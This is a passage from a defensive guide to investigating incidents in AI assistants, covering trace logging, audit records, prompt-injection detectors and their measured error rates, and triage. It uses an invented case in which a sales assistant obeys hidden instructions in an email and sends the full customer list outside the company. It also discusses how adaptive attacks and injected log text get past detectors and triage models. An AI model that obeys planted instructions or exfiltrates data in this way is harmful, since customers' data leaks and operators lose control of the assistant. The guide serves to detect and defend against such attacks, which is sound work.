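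In the following invented trace, the sales assistant handles one new email overnight. The application starts a run for each email and ends the run when the assistant sends a message. Step 1 is the parent of the other five steps.

| Step and time | Default fields | Opt-in fields | The company's own fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run starts, 02:14:03 | Agent invoked | Task: answer this email | For salesperson A. Reyes; system prompt version 14 |
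| 2. Read email, 02:14:04 | Tool "read email" | Text of email 7781, with the hidden instruction | Sender outside the company; hash of the text |
| 3. Model call, 02:14:05 | Model version; temperature 0.2; 3,100 tokens in, 40 out | Full context; output asks for all customers (call c1) | Injection filter: passed |
| 4. Look up customers, 02:14:08 | Tool "find customers"; call c1 | Query: all; result: a file of 4,180 records | Account "sales-assistant" |
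| 5. Model call, 02:14:09 | Model version; temperature 0.2; 3,200 tokens in, 60 out | Full context; output asks to send the file (call c2) | Injection filter: passed |
| 6. Send email, 02:14:11 | Tool "send email"; call c2 | Outside recipient; file attached | Address limit: 1 in the message text, 50 allowed, passed |

A responder can read the trace backwards from the leak. The identifiers c2 and c1 link each tool call to the model output that requested it. The model first output a request for the customer list in step 3, when the only outside text in its context was email 7781. If the recipient's address appears in that email and nowhere else in the context, hidden text is a much better explanation than a mix-up between suppliers. The last row also shows that the address limit failed because it counted addresses in the message and didn't open the attachment.

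After a mix-up, by contrast, the trace would show an email with no such instruction, and the recipient would probably be another supplier. If a thief had used the assistant's mail password, the mail server would have a record of the message, but there might be no trace from the assistant. This is why the Coalition also wants investigators to have the logs of surrounding components, such as web servers and databases.

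With only the default fields, the responder would learn that the assistant read an email, looked up customers and sent a message within eight seconds, which it also does when it works properly.

A trace includes only the steps that software records. Some companies send all model calls through a gateway, a single checkpoint that logs them. Wang, writing for a company that sells a gateway, notes that a gateway misses retrieval and tools that run inside the application. Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and if a company keeps a random one in ten, there is a 90% chance that it has discarded any particular trace it later needs.

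### What customers can get from hosted services

A company that builds an application on a provider's model can log every prompt and answer, because its own software sends and receives them. With a finished product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company depends on what the provider records.

Copilot's audit records need no setup beyond the organisation's general auditing. Microsoft lists their contents:

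- the user, the time and the application
- the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed, and whether it read, created or changed them
- a flag on each item in which Microsoft's software detected an indirect injection, and one on each prompt in which it detected a jailbreak
- the name and version of the model, and of any agent involved

Microsoft's audit records identify each prompt and answer by number but don't include the text. Microsoft says explicitly that for agents customers build in Copilot Studio, the audit log contains only the transcript's identifier. Another Microsoft product tries to retrieve the chat itself.

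Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* explains that the system stores compliance copies of Copilot conversations in the organisation's mailboxes, partly in hidden folders, and that the organisation's own policies determine how long they last. Audit records last 180 days by default, depending on the licence. If an organisation deletes conversations after 30 days, a responder on day 60 will have the audit record but not the text it points to.

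For an attack like EchoLeak, today's audit record should list the attacker's email among the items Copilot accessed. It would not contain the image address with the stolen data, so the responder would need the stored answer to find it. The injection flag might not help either. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier, so a missing flag does not rule out an injection.

Microsoft can also log the use of other companies' AI applications and keeps those records for 180 days, but the customer has to switch this logging on and pay by the number of records. A company that uses chatbots from several providers may therefore have good records of one and none of the others.

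Before they need the logs, customers of Amazon Bedrock or any other service that hosts models should find out whether the service logs model calls by default, whether the log includes the text, whether it cuts off long prompts, and how long entries are kept. They should also ask which tools run on the provider's side, because the customer may have no record of what those tools do, as in ShadowLeak.

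### When the audit log itself had a gap

Copilot's audit records have been incomplete before. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* describes a report to Microsoft that some records lacked data about files. Microsoft fixed the problem, and the records now include the SharePoint files that Copilot reviewed to write its answers.

An affected record would have been worse than a missing log, which an investigator would recognise as a gap in the evidence. Because the record listed no files, it would have looked as if Copilot had answered without opening any, and an investigator could have cleared Copilot on that basis. Anyone who relies on older records needs to know when the fix took effect and should look for other evidence of file access. A customer can look for such gaps by asking Copilot to summarise a known file and checking that the audit record names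 it.

### Privacy against evidence

Prompts contain whatever people type or paste, including health problems, salaries and customers' details. A full log of an assistant's conversations may be among the company's most sensitive data, and would be worth stealing. Microsoft advises companies to decide before an incident how to balance privacy against the needs of an investigation, because the decision gets no easier under time pressure. Meghnagi and colleagues add that a log is useless if the company can't legally keep it.

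Masking replaces names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders before storage. It suits routine analysis but can remove evidence. In the customer list case, a filter that masks every email address would hide the most important fact, which is the address that received the list. Using the same placeholder for an address every time helps, because a responder can still see that "address 52" appears in both the supplier's email and the outgoing message. The responder then needs a separate, locked table to find the real address.

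A company can also keep the full text in a separate store and put only a reference to it in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, although its conventions did not yet define a standard form for the reference. Analysts see the steps and request the text when they need it. This preserves all the evidence but delays analysts, especially at night, when the person who approves access may be unavailable. The company needs an emergency procedure that lets someone open the store at those times and logs the access.

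Keeping text for only a short time limits how much a thief or a curious employee can read, but some attacks are discovered late. Meghnagi and colleagues imagine a company that discovers an injection attack three weeks after it began. If the company kept only two weeks of text, it could not see how the attack started. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text for a month or two and the other fields for much longer, and to suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

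Storing hashes instead of text protects privacy best but limits an investigation most. A responder who has found a malicious email can use its hash to find every request that included the identical passage. But a responder who has only hashes can't find reworded versions or read the attack. Hashes of short, predictable values such as phone numbers give little protection, because anyone can hash every possible number and compare the results. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

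### How much storage it takes

Companies sometimes object that full logging would take too much space. The table below estimates the storage needed for an assistant that handles 100,000 requests a day. It assumes three model calls per request, each with 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, at four bytes per token, plus 3 kilobytes per request for the other fields. The middle row assumes that only 2,000 tokens of each request's input are new, because system prompts and common documents recur and each model call repeats the previous call's context.

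| What the company keeps | Per request | Per day | For 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields without text | 3 KB | 0.3 GB | 54 GB |
| Fields, and each new piece of text once | 16 KB | 1.6 GB | 288 GB |
| Fields, and the full text of every model call | 80 KB | 8 GB | 1.44 TB |

At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, even the last row would cost about 29 dollars a month to store. A SIEM can cost more because vendors often charge for each gigabyte ingested. At an assumed 3 dollars per gigabyte, sending the full text to the SIEM would cost about 720 dollars a month, while sending the fields alone would cost about 27. This is another reason to send only the fields to the SIEM and keep the text elsewhere.

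The result depends heavily on the type of assistant. A coding agent that makes 100 model calls per request, with 50,000 tokens in each, would produce about 20 megabytes per request and 2 terabytes a day. At that volume, storing repeated text only once becomes necessary. Images and audio would add more.

### Testing the logs

A tester can check whether the logs are good enough by staging an incident. With the system owner's permission, the tester writes an ordinary-looking document and hides a harmless instruction in it, for example to end the answer with the phrase "blue heron 41" and save that phrase to memory. Only a test account should be able to retrieve the document. The tester then asks the assistant a question that makes it read the document, and repeats this several times because the model may not follow the instruction.

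Next, the tester deletes the document, as an attacker might, and hands the case to a colleague who doesn't know what happened. The colleague hears only that the assistant gave a strange answer on Tuesday afternoon. Working from the logs alone, with perhaps an hour to do it, the colleague has to establish:

- which text caused the answer, word for word
- who put it there, and when
- what the assistant did in response, including the memory entry
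- which user and which account it acted for
- which versions of the model and system prompt were running
- which other requests included the same text

Each item the colleague can't establish indicates a field missing from the records. If the log records a document's identifier but not its text, the company needs to keep copies of the documents. If the phrase is in memory and nobody can tell which request put it there, the company needs to record a trace identifier with each memory write.

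The tester should hand over a second case in which the assistant simply made a mistake, such as mixing up two products with similar names, because a colleague who expects an attack may see one in any log. If the colleague can't tell the two cases apart, the logs are not yet good enough for a real incident. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends regular drills in log analysis, and this test can be one of them. The test is worth repeating whenever the company changes its model, its agent software or its logging library, because any of these changes can drop a field from the logs without warning.

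## Detection tools and how far to trust their alerts

An assistant that handles 100,000 requests a day produces far more log entries than anyone can read, so software has to pick out the few that deserve attention. Some detectors check text before it reaches the model, some check the model's output, and some monitor the assistant's actions instead of the text. Where a detector is placed matters as much as how it works. One that checked only users' messages would have missed the hidden text in the supplier's email, because that text reached the model as the result of a tool call.

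### Text rules

A text rule describes wording that its author considers suspicious. Roccia, who proposed the term "indicators of prompt compromise", also developed NOVA, an open-source language for writing these rules. Its layout is based on YARA, which analysts use to describe malware. The project's page, fr0gger's *NOVA*, lists three kinds of condition. The following invented rule uses all three to look for emails like the supplier's.

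```
rule CustomerDataRequest
{
    keywords:
        $list = /customer (list|database)/i
    semantics:
        $send = "send customer records to an outside address" (0.6)
    llm:
        $check = "Does this text tell an AI assistant to send out data?" (0.7)
    condition:
        keywords.$list or semantics.$send or llm.$check
}
```

The keyword condition matches exact text or a pattern. It fires on a harmless sentence such as "we'd love to join your customer list" and misses "everyone who buys from you". The semantic condition compares embeddings and matches when the similarity reaches 0.6, so it can catch the second phrase, although Ravia's experiment showed how far altered characters can lower such scores. The third condition sends a question to a language model and matches when the score reaches 0.7. It works best on new wording, but the model has to read the attacker's text, which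 may influence its answer.

Because the last line joins the conditions with "or", any one of them is enough to trigger an alert. Replacing "or" with "and" would prevent most false alarms but would also let many of the attacks go undetected.

The conditions also differ in speed. Nova Hunting's *Nova-tracer Skill*, which documents a tool built on NOVA, lists about 1 millisecond for a keyword check, 50 for a similarity check and 500 to 2,000 for a model query. If each model query took one second, checking a million prompts a day would mean an average of about 12 queries running at once. OWASP suggests fast keyword matching as a first filter, with semantic analysis for suspicious prompts and human review for the riskiest. However, an attack with no suspicious keywords would never reach the slower checks that might have caught it.

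Nova Hunting maintains a public collection of rules. A post by dogesec explains how to share a NOVA rule in STIX, a standard format for threat information. It shares the whole rule rather than a single literal sentence, which would be too brittle. A company still needs to test borrowed rules on its own text, and the page for NOVA's version 0.1.2 warns that the software is a beta and may have bugs.

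### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or harmless text. It then scores each new text, and the team chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

Most of these classifiers are small enough to run on every email and web page before an agent reads it. They usually process one piece of text at a time, without information about who wrote it or what the user asked for.

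Some detectors instead use the numbers that a language model computes while it reads a text. *PIShield* (2025) takes this approach and reports few false alarms and few missed attacks on its test data over a range of thresholds. A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't see those numbers, so this method mainly suits companies that run their own models.

### Output filters and canary strings

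One of OWASP's example rules fires when a model's output matches a pattern for secrets, such as the usual prefix and length of an API key. The automatic response is to block the output and replace the credentials. Because the filter checks only the output, it works however the attacker worded the request. But it catches a secret only if the secret has a recognisable form and the model hasn't paraphrased or translated it. The filter also has to scan everything that leaves the system, including attachments, which the address limit in the customer list case did not cover.

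A chatbot that quotes a sample key from a programming manual sets off the same rule. Replacing live credentials after every such alert could cause more disruption than the alert is worth, so the software should first check whether the key is real.

A canary string is random text that a company plants where nobody has a reason to copy it, such as in the system prompt. If a string planted there appears in an answer, the model has revealed at least part of the prompt. False alarms are rare because twenty random characters are very unlikely to appear by chance, though the company's own testers may set one off. The alarm misses leaks in which the model describes its instructions in its own words, because the answer won't contain the string.

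The company could also have added an invented customer to its database, with an email address that the security team monitors. Any mail to that address would mean the list had leaked, even if no log showed how. If the assistant had its own copy of the database with a different invented customer, the address would also show which copy had leaked. Mail to the address in the assistant's copy wouldn't prove an injection, because a thief using the assistant's account would have taken the same records.

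### Behavioural baselines

A baseline is a record of what an assistant normally does, and an alert fires when the assistant's behavior departs from that record. Suppose the sales assistant looks up one to five customers for almost every email. A request for 4,180 records is then far outside the baseline, regardless of the email's wording or the injection filter's result. Teams can set similar baselines for the tools an agent calls, the recipients it writes to and the number of documents it retrieves.

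It is hard to tell the cause from these alerts. The same jump can come from a mistaken lookup, a hidden instruction, a thief using the assistant's account, or a salesperson's request for a mailing to every customer. An attacker who takes only three records per email stays within the baseline. A new assistant has no baseline, and if an attack is under way when the team collects one, the baseline will include the attack as normal activity.

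Another useful pattern is a series of refusals followed by a success. OWASP recommends tracking users who gradually change a prompt until it gets past a filter. Legitimate users can produce the same sequence, such as a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose, gets a refusal and then explains where she works, or someone who clicks "try again" and succeeds because the model's answers vary. The pattern is most useful against direct injection and jailbreaks. The sender of a malicious email usually can't see whether the assistant refused, so they have less chance to refine the text.

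### How signals become alerts

Each detector writes its result to the SIEM as an event, with the time, user, source address and trace identifier. An alert rule counts matching events over a period, usually grouped by a field such as the source address. Datadog's real-time rules work this way. *Rule Keywords*, the manual for the log-analysis tool Sagan, gives the example of an alert that fires when one source address triggers an event more than 10 times in 300 seconds.

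OWASP's best-known kind of example has the same form: more than 50 failed content checks from one address in ten minutes. The suggested response is to suspend the API key and notify the person on call. Plenty of innocent events would also fire it:

- An office of several hundred people shares one internet address, and a new version of the filter starts to reject ordinary requests.
- A program resends a blocked request every few seconds because its developer treated the refusal as a network error.
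- The company's own testers run their weekly set of attacks.

Suspending the key in the first case would cut off the whole office. Grouping by user as well as address, which Sagan also allows, would prevent that false alarm. The rule would still miss the supplier's email, because that email could cause at most a few failed checks.

Another OWASP rule fires on an outbound transfer of a large .pt file, a common format for saved models, and responds by stopping outbound traffic and opening a ticket. A nightly backup to another data centre would also trigger it, as would a researcher publishing a model with permission. The team can list approved destinations and senders in advance to avoid these false alarms. A real alert would most often mean a conventional intrusion.

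### Labels from MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. OWASP advises teams to map every alert rule to one of these catalogues or to OWASP's own list of the ten main risks for language models, so that analysts quickly understand what an alert could mean. For example, a rule that detects hidden instructions in emails might carry the ATLAS label AML.T0051, "LLM Prompt Injection".

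A team can list the ATLAS techniques that matter for its assistant and see which ones have no detection rule. Shared labels also let companies compare incidents even if their security products use different names. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends planning exercises around ATLAS techniques and submitting new cases to the ATLAS catalogue. In a mixed incident, a team can put an ATT&CK label on a stolen password and an ATLAS label on a planted document so that neither part is overlooked.

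An alert's label records what the rule was meant to detect, so a false alarm carries the same label as a real attack. OWASP's example maps 50 failed content checks to prompt injection, although the checks might have failed because of swearing. An analyst who reads "prompt injection" at the top of a ticket may start looking for evidence of that attack, so the ticket should also show what the rule measured.

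### Measured detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Either rate can look excellent in a test that doesn't measure the other.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, set the threshold so that only 0.1% of harmless texts raised an alarm. Their own detector caught 65.3% of the attacks in their test data, while PromptGuard, the best of the earlier detectors, caught 9.4%. Their detector had an advantage because they trained it on a separate part of the same collection. The tests left out tool calls and multi-turn conversations.

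The form of the text mattered a great deal in a larger comparison. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on the text that tools return to an agent. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two simulated workplaces, AgentDojo and τ-bench, first without attacks and then with attacks planted in the data. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and team chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. The third test, BIPIA, places attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

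The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, but its last column shows false alarms at the default threshold.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | False alarms, AgentDojo / τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% / 11.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% / 46.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% / 66.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% / 0.0% |
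| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% / 0.7% |

A team that chose its detector by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which missed almost every AgentDojo attack. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA texts in PIGuard's published training data. None of them were attacks used in the main test, but they came from the same source and had the same form. The training data also contained most of the attack sentences used in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. This didn't improve detection, as PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text resembling tool results, did best on both agent tests, though its training data contained none of their attacks.

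PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00. A false alarm like this can stop an agent's whole task, and the risk grows with each text the agent reads. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo results, which affected 59.8% of the tasks. Even if a detector flagged only 1% of harmless tool results, an agent that read 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent.

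Detectors that flagged many harmless results on one agent test mostly did so on the other, but a good detection rate on one only weakly predicted a good rate on the other. Liu also gave two general-purpose language models the user's request and asked them whether each tool result tried to make the assistant do something else. The models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the agent tests, fewer than the best classifiers did.

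*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examined harmless text more closely. Its best detector scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The detector flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in the ordinary test, but 31% of a set of harmless prompts on security, instructions and similar subjects, drawn from public collections. Raising the threshold would not have solved this, because many of the false alarms had scores close to the maximum.

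Simple keyword rules had the same weakness. In the ordinary test, they caught 3.5% of the attacks and flagged no harmless texts, but they flagged 23% of the harmless look-alikes. The look-alikes were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't predict an average company's false-alarm rate. They do suggest that responders could set off the detectors during an incident by pasting the malicious email into tickets, chats and perhaps an assistant.

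Detection was also unreliable on new subjects. One of Shire and Kim's detectors caught almost every attack in medical, legal and financial text but only 44% in text about programming. It also flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts, although that figure varied widely between training runs.

All these tests used fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using attacks that adapt to the defence. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that examined eight defences against indirect injection and got past all of them.

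Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with a lot of computing power, and some of their tests gave the attacker more access than a stranger sending an email would have. The attack success rates also can't be converted into detection rates, because many of the defences weren't detectors. But in a competition with over 500 participants, people also succeeded in all their scenarios. Liu therefore treats the detection rates in the table as upper limits.

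### Why most alerts can be false

Jacob and colleagues point out that harmless traffic usually far outweighs attacks, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. This is the base-rate problem. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day and 10 are malicious. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 9.5 of the malicious prompts on average and about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be real. If each alert took five minutes to read, reading them all would take more than 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

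The team can instead call an analyst only when a second signal also fires. If that signal is independent of the first, with an 80% detection rate and a 0.5% false-alarm rate, it cuts the 9.5 true alerts to 7.6 and the 10,000 false ones to 50. Of the remaining alerts, 13% are real, and an analyst can read all 58 in a day.

Here, two signals are independent if the second is no more likely to fire on a harmless prompt the first has flagged than on any other harmless prompt. Two detectors that react to the same words are not independent. The table shows how quickly the benefit disappears, with the number of true alerts held at 7.6 for simplicity.

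| Alert when | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector fires | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Both fire, independently | 7.6 | 50 | 13% |
| Both fire, and the second flags 20% of the first's false alarms | 7.6 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Both fire, and all the second's false alarms are also the first's | 7.6 | 5,000 | 0.15% |

At these rates, the two signals together catch between 7.5 and 8 of the 10 attacks, whether or not they are independent. Dependence between them can, however, increase false alerts a hundredfold.

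Combining a keyword rule with a classifier does little to reduce false alarms, since Shire and Kim found that both tend to flag harmless text about security. A classifier for incoming email and a baseline of usual recipients for outgoing email should share fewer false alarms. OWASP's example of a combined alert requires a 20% drop in the model's confidence and a threefold rise in unfamiliar inputs, but launching a product in a new country could easily cause both without an attack.

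Requiring both signals also gives an attacker two chances to avoid an alert. If an attacker adapts to the classifier and its detection rate falls from 95% to 20%, the pair catches 1.6 of the 10 attacks. The team should therefore log single alerts so analysts can search them later, and let a few severe signals, such as the export of a whole customer database, trigger a call on their own.

The same detector can be far more useful once something has gone wrong. Suppose a trace contains one outside email, and the responder puts the chance that it holds hidden instructions at 10%. At the first detector's rates, a flag raises that chance to 91% and a pass lowers it to 0.6%. But the 95% detection rate may not apply to this attacker, and if the rate is 20%, a pass lowers the chance only to 8%. The "passed" entries in the invented trace of the customer list leak are therefore weak evidence against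 an attack.

### Language models that sort alerts

A language model can do the first reading of alerts and logs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes instructions for having a model match the behaviour in a threat report to ATT&CK, propose searches and note which techniques a SIEM's logs can't reveal. Hugging Face has used models to go through attack logs. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests using AI to gather the data for a first assessment and to summarise evidence. Such a model could summarise the email, the customer lookup and the outgoing message in one short account within seconds. The Coalition doesn't report how much time this saves or how many real attacks the models dismiss.

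Those errors matter because a triage model is another detector, with its own detection and false-alarm rates. If it reads the same text as the classifier that raised the alert, it may well make the same mistakes.

The logs can also contain text meant to influence the model. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes malware that opens with a long comment, which a computer ignores when it runs the program. The comment appears to be aimed at AI tools that analyse the file. In a badly designed tool, it could make the model refuse the task or reach a verdict before reaching the malicious code. Conventional methods such as YARA rules still work on the file.

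Prompt logs are a harder case because, after an injection, they contain text written to control a language model. An email that told the sales assistant to keep quiet could also stop the model that reviews its logs from reporting the export, or could describe the export as an authorised test. The email used to take the data would then also have prevented the alert.

The Coalition warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools and recommends running them in isolated environments. It also makes sense to let a triage model rank and summarise alerts but leave closing them to a person. Ordinary software can calculate the important facts from the log fields, such as how many records were sent and whether the recipient was outside the company, and show them beside the model's summary. If the model refuses or returns an unusable answer, the alert should go to an analyst. Someone should also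 read a random sample of the alerts the model ranked lowest, with a few staged attacks mixed in.

### Testing a detector on the company's own traffic

Liu recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool results, because the rate on ordinary prose is a poor predictor of the rate on tool results. A team can do this by running the detector for a week or two with blocking turned off. Almost all the traffic will be harmless, so the share the detector flags is close to its false-alarm rate. Analysts still need to read a sample of the flagged texts in case some are real attacks. The team should also count how many tasks the detector would have stopped.

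A small test can make a detector's false-alarm rate look lower than it is. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless texts would also raise no false alarms in a test of that size about one time in twenty. At a million harmless texts a day, that rate would produce 9,000 false alerts.

To measure detection, the team plants known attacks in copies of its own emails, documents and database results, and runs the detector on each copy with and without the attack. It should choose attacks that the detector's developers are unlikely to have used for training, and ask the vendor what the training data contained. If the detector catches 160 of 200 planted attacks, the detection rate is 80%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance, and attacks of a different kind could give a very different result.

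Security teams should score a detector separately on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses one test set that pairs attacks with deliberately confusing harmless prompts, and another without such prompts. A company could build its own set of harmless look-alikes from security newsletters, training material and emails that give staff instructions. An authorised tester should then try to get past the detector over several rounds, and the team should report that result separately too.

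It also helps to check how the application presents text to the detector. Sheltron, a detector in Liu's study, accepts a label for the source of each text. It flagged 85.6% of the harmless τ-bench results when they were labeled "other" and 4.4% when they were correctly labeled as tool results.

The team can set the threshold based on how much time analysts have to read alerts. If they can spend two hours a day at five minutes per alert, they can read 24. For a million texts a day, that allows a false-alarm rate of 0.0024%, far below the 1% and 0.1% in the published tests. The team then measures how many planted attacks the detector catches at that threshold, using traffic from a different week. If the detector catches very few, the team can still log its scores for responders to search after another signal raises an alarm.

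## Sorting an alert in the first hour

When an alert reaches an analyst, the harm may still be going on. Microsoft advises responders to prioritize stopping it but to investigate at the same time. They rarely have time to prove a cause in the first hour, so they need a working classification that is good enough to decide which records to pull and which specialists to call. They should expect to revise it.

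Symptoms alone are a poor basis for classifying an alert. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, points out that an AI incident can look like malware, a compromised account or a data breach.

### OWASP's indicators by layer

OWASP divides an AI system into four layers and lists signs of "AI compromise" and "cyber compromise" for each. The table gives the main signs.

| Layer | Signs of AI compromise | Signs of cyber compromise |
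|---|---|---|
| Model (weights, training data, behaviour) | Sudden drop in accuracy; new behaviour after retraining; hash mismatch; wrong answers to a specific trigger; malicious code in the model file | Corrupted or missing model files; hash mismatch between the repository and the local copy; unauthorised API access to the weights |
| Implementation (code, pipelines, APIs) | Unexpected changes to AI code; a surge of queries that could reconstruct the model; components from unverified sources | Unauthorised remote logins or use of API keys; a compromised developer account that pushes a malicious model update |
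| System (storage, computing power) | Unauthorised access to a model or dataset; heavy processor use with no job running; large transfers of model files | Unauthorised access to cloud resources, such as training servers; malware or cryptominers on AI hardware |
| Runtime (live inputs and outputs) | Confidential data in answers; harmful outputs outside the system's purpose; many queries with small variations | Unauthorised code running in the AI environment; unusual processes; a process that gains extra permissions |

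Responders can use this table as a checklist of places to look, but they often can't use it to decide which column a case belongs in. A hash mismatch, for example, appears in both. Unauthorised access to a model is a sign of AI compromise, and unauthorised access to its training server is a sign of cyber compromise. Someone stealing the weights usually has to get into the server to reach the model, so a single theft produces both signs.

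Other entries overlap in the same way. OWASP lists cryptominers, programs that use someone else's hardware to earn cryptocurrency, under cyber compromise, but it lists the heavy processor use they cause under AI compromise. The typed prompt that made MathGPT run unauthorised code was an attack on an AI system, but a responder who noticed the code first would have started in the cyber column.

The table also has no column for incidents without an attacker. Accuracy can fall because customers have changed their habits, and a model can produce a harmful answer by chance. OWASP describes both elsewhere in its guide. The table falls short because its columns mostly sort signs by the part of the system they affect, while the four-way distinction depends on how the harm came about.

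### AWS's seven elements

AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* (2024) comes from the company's customer incident response team. It has responders examine seven things:

- *Access*: whether the organisation still controls its accounts, and whether anyone else is using them.
- *Infrastructure changes*: whether anyone has altered the servers, databases or websites around the application.
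- *AI changes*: whether anyone has altered the models, application code, guardrails or logging.
- *Data store changes*: whether anyone has altered the documents, training data, agents or plugins.
- *Invocation*: what went into the model and what came out.
- *Private data*: which confidential data the application can reach, and whether anyone has read or changed it.
- *Agency*: what the application can do on its own, such as sending email, and whether it has done anything unauthorised.

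AWS illustrates the method with an invented case. Someone finds credentials in a public code repository and uses them to gain full access to a company's cloud account. The intruder looks through the models and guardrails on Amazon Bedrock, requests access to more models, removes the guardrails and uploads false data to the store that the application retrieves from. The account's ordinary log covers most of these steps. But Bedrock records prompts and answers only if the customer switches this on, and the company hadn't, so its responders can't find out what the intruder asked the models.

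By the definitions used here, the false data makes this incident both a conventional intrusion and an attack on an AI system. AWS's stated aim in the example is to determine what the intruder accessed, modified, created or deleted, so the responders already know that someone broke in. The method is thorough about where to look after a break-in, but it gives no rule for deciding whether one happened. Its questions about the model's input cover what the text contained but not who wrote it.

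### Five questions that separate the cases

The sequence below draws on OWASP's criteria, AWS's method and how the attacks work. No organisation has published or tested it. A responder can ask the questions in order and stop early if the answers are clear.

**Is an AI system on the path from the first event to the harm?** The path is the chain of events in which each one led to the next. A model is not on this path just because it runs on an affected server. If no AI system is on the path, conventional incident procedures apply.

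Responders can misclassify an alert because nobody recognised the AI system involved. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) reports from his work as head of AWS's response team that AI systems create service accounts, keys and other credentials that never appear in responders' inventories. An unfamiliar account name in a log may therefore belong to an AI assistant that another department set up.

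An attacker's own AI doesn't count as part of the path. In the NIST slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) notes that some incidents may involve AI only on the attacker's side. A company that receives a phishing email has to find out who clicked on it, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it. Responders can add the label "AI-operated" when they find evidence for it, but the label seldom changes what they do in the first hour.

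**Did the harmful act come through the model or bypass it?** A responder can take the record of the act, such as an entry in the mail server's log, and look for the tool call that requested it. If the trace contains a matching call a second earlier, the act came through the model. If the logging is complete and there is no match, somebody or something else used the account. AWS's agency element can shorten this check, because an assistant without permission to send email can't have sent one.

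Cloud logs can help when there is no trace. According to AWS, when a generative AI application calls another service, the fields for source address and calling software contain the name of the AI service. An ordinary command-line program in those fields would suggest that someone used the credentials directly. The field for calling software is weak evidence on its own, because the caller can often set it.

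**What was in the model's context, and who could have written it?** The responder looks through the context for text that asks for the harmful act. The best evidence is a detail in the act that could only have come from that text, such as an unfamiliar recipient's address. The responder then works out who could have written the text, which could be anyone if it arrived in an email, but perhaps only three administrators if it was in the system prompt.

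Finding no such text is informative only if the log contains the full context, including memory. Even then, a backdoor could respond to a trigger that looks harmless to a reader.

**Did any login, process or file change look unusual before the model acted?** An odd login an hour earlier suggests a break-in. An odd process a minute afterwards may result from the injection, because a hijacked agent can itself start unusual processes or change files. The search should go back weeks if the records allow it, since an intruder may have stolen the credentials long before using them.

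A clean result has several possible explanations. AWS warns that its threat-detection service, GuardDuty, won't detect an attacker who uses only an application's public interface. A careful attacker with a stolen password may also leave little unusual activity.

**Did the model, system prompt or data change recently?** An authorised change just before the trouble makes a failure without an attacker more likely, while a change nobody can account for makes an intrusion more likely. Sometimes only the data has changed. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its users. People fed it extremist messages, and within hours it was posting offensive ones. OWASP counts this as poisoning and notes that nobody breached Microsoft's servers.

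An incident's timing can suggest its cause but does not prove it. If a company edits its system prompt once a week, about 29% of unrelated incidents will fall within two days after an edit.

The next table turns the answers into a provisional class.

| What the answers establish | Provisional class |
|---|---|
| The act went round the model, after an unusual login, process or file change | Conventional intrusion |
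| The act came out of the model, an attacker's text asked for it, and there is no sign of a break-in | Attack on an AI system |
| The act came out of the model, and the attacker's text got there through a stolen account or a server break-in | Both |
| The act came out of the model, the full context contains no hostile instruction, and nothing else was unusual | AI failure without an attacker |
| The records can't show whether the model produced the act, or what it had read | Undecided |

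Some cases fit none of these rows. If an act bypassed the model and there was no break-in, the cause may be an employee's mistake, an employee's abuse of legitimate access, or an ordinary software bug. "Undecided" is an acceptable result for the first hour, and the responder should write down which missing record would settle the question.

### A customer list sent at 02:10

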